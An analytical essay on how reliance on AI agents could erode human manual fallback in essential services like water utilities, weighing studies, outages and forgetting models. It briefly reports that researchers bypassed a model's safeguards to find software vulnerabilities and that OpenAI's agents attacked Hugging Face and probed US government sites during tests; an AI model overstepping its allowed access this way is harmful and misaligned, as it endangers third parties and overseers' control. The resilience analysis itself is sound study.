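Norsk Hydro and Asahi lost computers that held orders and passed on instructions, but people still decided what to make. If AI agents had been running operations, they might have been making those decisions too. Writers on AI suggest five ways agents could weaken manual fallback more than earlier automation did, and the evidence for them is uneven.

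| Proposed difference | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents take over judgement as well as routine | Experiments, mostly on beginners |
| They spread through many occupations at once | Figures on use, but little on what it does to fallback |
| They remove the junior posts in which experts train | Payroll and hiring data, with the cause in dispute |
| They change a process faster than anyone rewrites its procedures | Dates of model releases, but little on procedures |
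| Many organisations depend on a few suppliers | Market estimates, and failures of other shared software |

### Judgement, breadth and speed

An engineer can list everything a conventional pump controller does, so an operator who takes over knows which tasks she has to do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Suppose the hypothetical utility's agents have been keeping the pressure low on one street to protect a cracked main. An operator who restores the standard setting could burst the main. A log of the agents' decisions would help only if she found the right entry in time.

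Some evidence suggests that AI weakens judgement. Programmers who learned with an assistant were worse at finding errors, and Polish doctors found fewer growths after AI was introduced, though neither group had handed over a whole job. Even staff at AI companies may keep most of the judgement. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, published in December 2025. They mostly gave Claude, Anthropic's AI system, low-stakes tasks that were easy to check. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. The share of work they can hand over may well be higher now.

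The use of AI across many jobs matters because people in one job often help those in another keep working when systems fail. During the 2019 cyberattack on Norsk Hydro, a sales manager's printout kept a plant supplied with orders. If agents had been handling sales, purchasing and maintenance planning too, the staff who might have improvised would have lost their tools the same morning. In February 2025, Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude that people in about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Physical jobs hardly appeared in those conversations. A water mechanic's work may therefore change slowly even as agents take over the desk jobs that support it.

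*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) argues that AI can enter a workflow faster than an organisation can revise how it manages the work, but offers no measurements of this. Release dates are a rough guide to how fast the technology changes. Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. If a utility always used the latest version and reviewed its procedures every February, those procedures could have been four versions behind by autumn. But a new model doesn't necessarily change how a plant runs, and a cautious utility could skip most of the upgrades.

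### The loss of junior posts

If agents do the simple work, employers have less reason to hire the beginners who used to learn from it. In an August 2025 analysis of US payroll records, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

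Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini, at Harvard, studied about 285,000 US firms and found that those that adopted generative AI later employed fewer juniors than those that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. This is what we would expect if AI were closing the route by which people become experts.

The cause is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in other respects. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. Most of the affected American jobs are in fields such as software and customer service, so they are weak evidence about power stations and waterworks, which were short of recruits before AI agents existed.

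A shortage of experts would appear long after the decision that caused it. Suppose a company takes ten years to train a senior engineer. If it stopped hiring beginners in 2026, it could keep promoting people it had already hired until about 2036. Until then, its managers would save money every year and see no loss of expertise.

### How far agents have got

Agents are most common in software. Hua cites a dataset of nearly 7.7 million pull requests (proposed code changes) that six coding agents had opened on GitHub by the end of March 2026. Adoption has been slower in other work. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere, but no more than 10% said so for any one business function. Those shares have probably risen since.

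Whether an AI gives advice or acts matters for manual fallback. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a system that needs a person's approval to proceed from one that acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. If the system becomes unavailable, people who approved its decisions still have practice at making them, unless they approved everything out of habit. People who only watched it may not have made such a decision for years.

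In essential services, most reported uses of the newer AI models are advisory. In July 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator planned to try generative AI for reading reports on out-of-service power stations and lines, which engineers had been scanning by hand. The AI that runs treatment at Hwaseong controls equipment directly, but it uses conventional machine learning. Official guidance still advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

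An AI system that starts out giving advice can end up in control once people trust it. Google first used an AI system to recommend settings for cooling its data centres. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so in 2018 Google let the system adjust the cooling itself every five minutes. Google kept a conventional control system ready, and operators could switch to it at any time. The AI system used conventional machine learning and was not an agent, but a water utility would face the same pressure to hand over control if its staff grew tired of copying an agent's chlorine settings into another screen.

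AI systems are now allowed to act directly in some narrow medical cases. In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Most doctors still renew prescriptions often, so they could resume doing it all themselves right away, but that might not be true after ten years.

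### When people lost ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the block began. Experienced Italian developers produced about as much as before, with a small drop in routine tasks such as fixing reported bugs. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the block. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT made many coding errors in 2023, which beginners were slow to notice and correct.

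Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and found that developers were less productive without ChatGPT. They object that the earlier study covered only the immediate aftermath. The two studies also used different samples and measures, so it is hard to say which is more accurate.

The ChatGPT ban was a mild test. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, too short a time for developers to forget how to program. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and many could bypass the block with software that hides a user's location.

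*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days and keep a diary. The participants took longer over their work than they expected, accepted lower standards and gave up on some tasks. Several found it awkward to ask other people for help, although two who asked found it more useful than AI. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

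The undergraduate's case is a small example of someone never learning a skill. The other cases are harder to interpret. Oh and colleagues see the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around instant help, not necessarily that they had lost ability. The participants also knew that the AI would be back in four days, so it made sense to postpone work such as essays, but a water utility couldn't postpone supplying a city.

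Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during unplanned ChatGPT outages. This suggests that some investors had come to rely on ChatGPT, but they may simply have waited until it returned.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most recent large withdrawal lasted longer. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored access on 1 July.

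Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days. Of their pull requests that identified a Claude model, 82% had named Fable 5. Within a day of the order, almost none used it. During the suspension, about 75% of these requests named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that was still available. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out and 5.2 after it returned.

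Hua also measured the share of pull requests merged within a week, comparing developers who had Fable 5 with 8,908 who had never used it. The share was an estimated 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers accepted almost all of their own requests, so this measure could miss a fall in quality. After the suspension, only 27% of the requests named Fable 5 again. Gizmodo, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that many businesses preferred cheaper models that did most of what they needed.

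This is good evidence that people can replace one model with another very quickly, and firms running agents could do it too. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, describes in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* moving every Fable 5 agent to Opus 4.8 by changing one setting. Cosmic was advertising that feature, but Hua's figures make the claim believable.

The episode is very poor evidence about manual fallback, because nobody had to work without AI. The developers had used Fable 5 for three days and went back to a familiar model from the same company, in the same program. Replacing the model would also need more care if the agents controlled equipment. The consultancy Gartner advised firms to choose the replacement themselves for each task and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate a change in quality, safety behaviour or use of tools, but a water plant has to keep running.

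The reason for the order also suggests a risk in relying on substitute models. The order followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several other models could find the same ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic was defending its product, but if it was right, a government that applied the standard consistently could have withdrawn several suppliers' newest models at once.

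### OpenAI's pauses

AI companies also withdraw models from their own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research computing clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later allowed a more restricted way of running code and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. A significant amount of this work was still on hold in mid-August, and the new security requirements added considerable cost and delay to research.

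In September, after another incident, OpenAI went further and decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered using the models as agents as well as improving them. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

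OpenAI does not appear to have published how its researchers worked without these models. They could have used older ones, done the work themselves or waited, and each would have different implications for manual fallback. The summer delays suggest that they could not fully replace the models, though the new security work also took time.

OpenAI could wait because research can usually be postponed. Its plans for security are more worrying. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A company that depended on its best models for defence would find it much harder to switch them off after an incident, because doing so would also remove its defences.

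### How AI could strengthen the fallback

People who expect AI to help with fallback can cite the ease of swapping models. They can also point out that an agent that changes how a plant runs can rewrite the instructions for running it by hand, within minutes and at almost no cost. Richmond's procedures were more than ten years old. If agents updated such documents after every change, and operators regularly tried them on the real equipment, the speed at which agents change a plant would no longer be a disadvantage.

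AI may also train people faster. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,172 customer-support staff, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems its users solved per hour by 15% on average. Staff with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as staff with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

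The original study also tested whether staff had learned anything from the assistant by measuring their work during outages. They still answered faster than they had before the assistant was introduced, especially if they had used it for longer. This is some of the best evidence against the view that AI must weaken people's skills. But these staff still read each problem and chose what to send, so the study provides little evidence about people who only watch an agent work.

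Whether people learn or lose skill may therefore depend on what they still have to do. Liu and colleagues suggest that trainees make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and sometimes receive plausible but wrong advice to catch. They also want less experienced staff to do some tasks unaided occasionally, to see whether the AI is teaching them or hiding a loss of skill. They cite an experiment with 199 people in which making users think first reduced their reliance on bad advice. The users liked that version less, so a supplier competing for customers might not offer it.

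At the hypothetical utility, an agent could describe an invented pump fault to one operator each night, ask her what she would do and then explain what she had missed. She would practise diagnosing faults far more often than she does with a quarterly drill. She would still need to practise with the real valves, and the utility would have to give her the time.

### When agents fail together

Switching models works only if another model is available and doesn't have the same fault. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provided 88% of the language-model services that businesses built into their own software. Three suppliers are much better than one, but if one failed, thousands of organisations would be looking for spare capacity at the other two on the same day.

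Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models failing in response to the same input (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Using models from different suppliers doesn't fully prevent this. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

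The fault can also be in the software around the models. Hua notes that in April 2026, a quality problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, affected both Opus 4.6 and its successor. Switching between them would not have helped. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Technicians had to repair large numbers of them one by one.

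Agents that pass work to each other can spread an error even if they use different models. Suppose a faulty meter makes one agent at the utility overestimate tomorrow's demand. A second agent then fills every tank, and a third sets the chlorine dose on the assumption that the water will leave quickly. But the water sits in the tanks and loses its chlorine. Reid and colleagues warn that agents meant to check each other's work can also reinforce each other's mistakes. A chlorine sensor at the far end of the network, connected to a simple alarm, would still warn of the low chlorine because it doesn't depend on the first agent's forecast.

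Many failures would stay local. A broken sensor or a mistyped instruction at one plant has no effect on the next town's agents, even if they use the same model. The number of agents that fail on an average day matters much less than whether they fail on the same day. Suppose 100 utilities each lose their agents one day in every 100, and a regional reserve of five crews can each run one plant by hand:

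| | Failures with separate causes | Failures with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of plants failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days when more than five plants fail | About one in five years | One in every 100 days |
| Plants without a crew on such a day | Usually one | 95 |

Suppliers can make shared failures rarer by releasing updates to a few customers first and watching for problems before releasing them to the rest, much as Reid and colleagues recommend increasing exposure in stages when testing. A utility can also keep an older model running on its own computers. Neither precaution would help much if a storm or a widespread power cut put every plant in an unfamiliar state at once.

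### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to remote staff before crossing. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

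The remote staff hadn't lost any skill, and the cars were mostly working as designed. There were too few people for so many requests. Waymo later told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. That can be plenty on a normal day, when cars get confused at different times and places:

staff needed = number of cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

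Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each need help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes one person a minute to handle. Ten people could keep up if the requests were evenly spaced, and 20 could comfortably handle uneven ones. If a blackout makes each moving car need help every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 people. With only 20, the queue grows until about 900 cars are waiting. It levels off there because the 100 cars still moving send about 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can handle.

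Waymo mainly sought to reduce the number of requests. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is cheaper than employing hundreds of people for a rare emergency and will probably work well in the next blackout. It would help less in an emergency Waymo hadn't anticipated, such as a fault that made every car misread the same road sign.

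A company that ran agents for 100 water utilities could make the same mistake by hiring only enough support engineers for the two or three plants that usually need help at once. It could still meet its promised response times for years. But after a bad update, the engineers could probably talk only a few utilities through manual operation on the first night, and the others would have to rely on whoever was on shift.

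## How long a lost capability takes to rebuild

A utility that has to rely on whoever is on shift could still recover if those people relearned manual operation fast enough. Optimists have good reasons to think they would. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that he relearned forgotten lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them. An emergency also gives people much more practice than a drill. At the hypothetical water utility, an operator who worked a 12-hour shift by hand every day for a week would get 84 hours of practice, more than she would get from two and a half years of quarterly drills.

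Need can also prompt a huge effort. During the Second World War, American shipyards hired many people with no shipbuilding experience to build Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel. The first took about eight months to build, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks.

Learning probably explains less of the Liberty shipyards' productivity gains than it seems to. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined records from Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that output per worker rose mostly as equipment per worker increased and quality fell. He measured quality by a ship's chance of developing fractures that endangered its crew. A water utility can't buy new equipment on the first night of an outage, and lower quality could make its water unsafe.

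### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

There is little evidence on how organisations recover after removing their automation. The accounting firm that Frimpong cites is a useful exception, because researchers interviewed its staff while they were still struggling.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees. Part of its work is calculating depreciation, the value that clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. Finnish companies can record different amounts for the same asset in their accounts and their tax returns, and an accountant has to keep track of the difference. For years, specialised software did this and produced a finished tax report at the push of a button. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked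 the feature, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

The accountants no longer knew how to calculate and report some types of depreciation. They also didn't know everything the old software had been doing, so they couldn't tell managers which features the new system needed. In this first study, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that for two years nobody had allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because nobody realised it was a separate task. A utility's operators might similarly go back to dosing chlorine by hand without knowing that the agents had also been correcting a faulty meter.

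Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, returned to the firm for more interviews and found that it had tried to guard against this problem. It had appointed one accountant to attend outside training and keep the others up to date, but that accountant left soon after the software was removed. The others had been free to skip the outside training, and one recalled that she often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software already handled the rules. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

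The accountants rebuilt their skills partly by studying the old software, which could still open old client records. They compared its figures with their own and copied its tax form into a spreadsheet to work out the logic. They also studied tax law, solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The firm made training compulsory and hired consultants from the software's supplier for the hardest cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The later study gives no date by which they had fully recovered.

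These two years are only a rough guide. No one tested the accountants' skills before, during or after, and the first study relied mainly on three people who had used both systems. The dates are also uncertain, since the firm used the software for over a decade according to the first study and for seven years according to the later one. The accountants also had other work to do, and might have relearned faster in an emergency.

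But the firm had advantages that a utility might lack. The supplier still employed experts, the old software still opened, and the firm could correct a wrong tax report later. One of the two main accountants had also done the job by hand before the software arrived, though the other was learning it for the first time.

### Organisational forgetting

Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss with production records. Factories usually need fewer hours of labour per unit as they gain experience. Organisational forgetting is the loss of that experience over time, whether because people forget, leave or stop following old routines. The standard equation is

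experience this month = (1 − f) × experience last month + output this month

where f is the fraction lost each month. If production stops, the share of experience left after n months is (1 − f)ⁿ.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* that shipyards' experience faded rapidly, so a yard's total past output greatly overstated what it still knew. The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15 to 25% a month. In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month on the L-1011 airliner, which needed more labour per plane after production slowed in the 1970s.

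These rates lead to very different results after a year. The last column below assumes that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per ship or aircraft by 20%.

| Estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after a year without production | Extra labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 15–25% | 14–3% | 87–204% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 61% | 17% |
| Thompson's later work on ships, as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% | 69–48% | 12–27% |

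The higher estimates are probably wrong. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the US National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies did, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo's 3 to 6% is therefore best treated as an upper range for Thompson's results.

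The aircraft estimate is also disputed. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker. They argue that other disruptions raised costs when production changed. Parts ran short, workers went on strike, and airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes took parts from unfinished ones. With these factors included, their model closely matched the actual costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, leaving little for forgetting to explain. Their case on the L-1011 is weaker because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

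Costs rose slightly at both companies around strikes and soon returned to normal. This is weak evidence about a plant where the experienced people have retired, because managers and supervisors who knew how to build the aircraft took the strikers' places on the production line and kept building them.

The equation can also be applied to drills by counting practice instead of output. Suppose a crew runs the plant by hand for one shift every quarter. If the crew loses 4% of its experience a month, that experience eventually levels off at about eight shifts' worth, but at 25% a month it never reaches two. Thompson's results therefore support the view that modest practice can maintain a fallback, though building ships is a very different job from diagnosing a water plant that has stopped working.

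A shipyard that loses experience usually builds ships more slowly but can still build them. Similarly, experience in the equation shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the equation can't describe a method that nobody remembers.

### How the United States lost Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on US submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank in 1989. By 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, was planning to extend their life and knew it would need more of the material.

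The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The NNSA had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Solving the production problems cost an extra $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year. The NNSA had identified the risk in 2000 but did not have usable Fogbank until 2008. Some of those eight years were lost because, the auditors found, the agency had a sensible plan for reducing the risk but carried it out badly.

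According to an article that year in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the new workers followed the old process as far as they could reconstruct it, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had never known that the finished material depended on this impurity, and the records omitted it.

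No retention programme could have captured this by interviewing those workers, because they didn't know it themselves. Their process had worked partly by luck. A water plant could have similar gaps in its knowledge. For example, an old filter might work only because a leaking valve keeps it wet, so a contractor who repaired the valve would stop the filter from working.

Fogbank also shows that a lost capability can be rebuilt. The United States did so after nearly two decades, with few records and almost none of the original staff. According to the Los Alamos article, the new team came to understand the process better than the people who had invented it. But the NNSA had a large budget and time to fail repeatedly, because the existing warheads remained in service while it worked. A city without water would not have that much time, and it probably would not have the laboratories either.

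### How many teachers are left

If some experts remain, rebuilding depends mainly on how quickly they can teach. Suppose a region's water utilities need 200 operators to run every plant by hand, and only ten people still know how. Each can train two others in 18 months, and everyone they train can then do the same:

| Time from start | Operators who can run a plant by hand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 18 months | 30 |
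| 3 years | 90 |
| 4.5 years | 270 |

Rebuilding therefore takes 4.5 years, if nobody leaves. After n rounds of training, the number of operators is

operators = starting number × (1 + k)ⁿ

where k is how many people each operator trains per round.

Because the number of experts triples each round, a region that starts with 30 would need two rounds, or three years, the same as one that starts with 60. Starting with three experts would take six years, and starting with one would take seven and a half. With none, nobody could teach the first round, and the region would have to rediscover the method, as the NNSA did. Keeping the last few experts is therefore worth far more than keeping a few extra when there are already dozens, and it should be fairly cheap.

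These times are optimistic. If 20% of operators leave in each round, the number of operators grows from 10 to 24, 58, 138 and then 332, and rebuilding takes six years. It also takes six years if nobody leaves but newly trained operators need another 18 months of experience before they can teach. In a region with only one expert, one illness could prevent training from starting.

The region could rebuild faster by hiring retired operators or borrowing some from elsewhere. A simulator or an AI tutor that still worked could also speed up training by letting each expert teach more than two people. The region could supply some water before it had all 200 operators, since ten might be enough to keep one or two important plants running from the first day.

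Training can also fail completely. The workforce grows only if

(1 + k) × (1 − d) > 1

where d is the share who leave in each round. In an emergency, the ten operators might be so busy running plants that each could train only a tenth of a person per round, or one newcomer between them. If 20% left each round, the multiplier would be 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the workforce would shrink until nobody was left. Once a region reaches that point, working its remaining experts harder makes recovery less likely, so it would do better to close some plants and free a few experts to teach.

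### Permanent, costly or harmless

A long rebuild time is dangerous only if the service can't wait and nothing else restores it first. For the hypothetical utility, three lengths of time matter:

- R, the rebuild time, counted from the start of the outage
- M, the maximum tolerable outage
- A, the time until the agents or a substitute return

If the operators can't run the plant at all when the agents become unavailable, water returns when they have relearned how or when the agents come back, whichever happens sooner:

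length of outage = the smaller of R and A

The harm becomes unacceptable if this is longer than M.

| Condition | Result of losing the manual skill |
|---|---|
| A is no longer than M | Harmless in this outage, because the agents return in time |
| A is longer than M, but R is not | Costly, because the utility has to retrain people in a hurry |
| A and R are both longer than M, but at least one is finite | Unacceptable harm, followed by recovery |
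| Neither the agents nor the skill ever return | Permanent |

Suppose the city can go three days without safe water. A fault that the vendor fixes in a day is harmless, even if the utility's staff could never have run the plant themselves. If the agents are unavailable for a month and the veterans need two days to relearn manual operation, the outage is damaging but tolerable. If they need a week, the city goes without safe water for four days longer than it can tolerate.

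The utility can improve its position by changing any of the three. Regular practice reduces R. Bottled water and tankers for ten days would increase M enough to make the week of relearning bearable, and would probably cost much less than a standby crew. A substitute model could reduce A to almost nothing, as it did for the programmers who lost Fable 5, unless the same cause disabled both models.

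The accounting firm and the NNSA each took years to rebuild because neither got its old system or experts back. They could wait that long because the firm could correct its clients' tax reports and the NNSA still had working warheads. The restarted grids recovered in hours because their crews had kept their restoration knowledge.

A permanent loss is hard to imagine for a city's water supply, because textbooks all over the world explain how to filter and chlorinate water, and engineers could build a crude new plant even if they never understood the old one. Permanent loss is more plausible for a service that needs many others to restart. A factory that makes control chips, for example, needs electricity, pure water, specialised chemicals and skilled staff from several countries. If the suppliers of all these had also lost their manual skills, each might have to wait for the others, and R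 could become very long for all of them. Nobody has measured how likely this is, and a partial service from any one of them could allow the others to start recovering.

A loss can also become permanent without any disaster. If every outage ends within a day, the utility never has a reason to rebuild its manual skills, and the last people who could teach them retire. This harms nobody while the agents keep working. But if the city later decides the agents are unsafe and wants to switch them off for good, it has to compare the time needed to rebuild those skills (R) with the time it can go without water (M). If R is three years and M is three days, the city can't switch the agents off suddenly without unacceptable harm.

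It could still switch the agents off gradually. They would keep running the plant for those three years while operators trained on it and took over one shift at a time. The loss would then be expensive but reversible, provided that the agents remained safe enough to use in the meantime and someone was left who could teach the operators.
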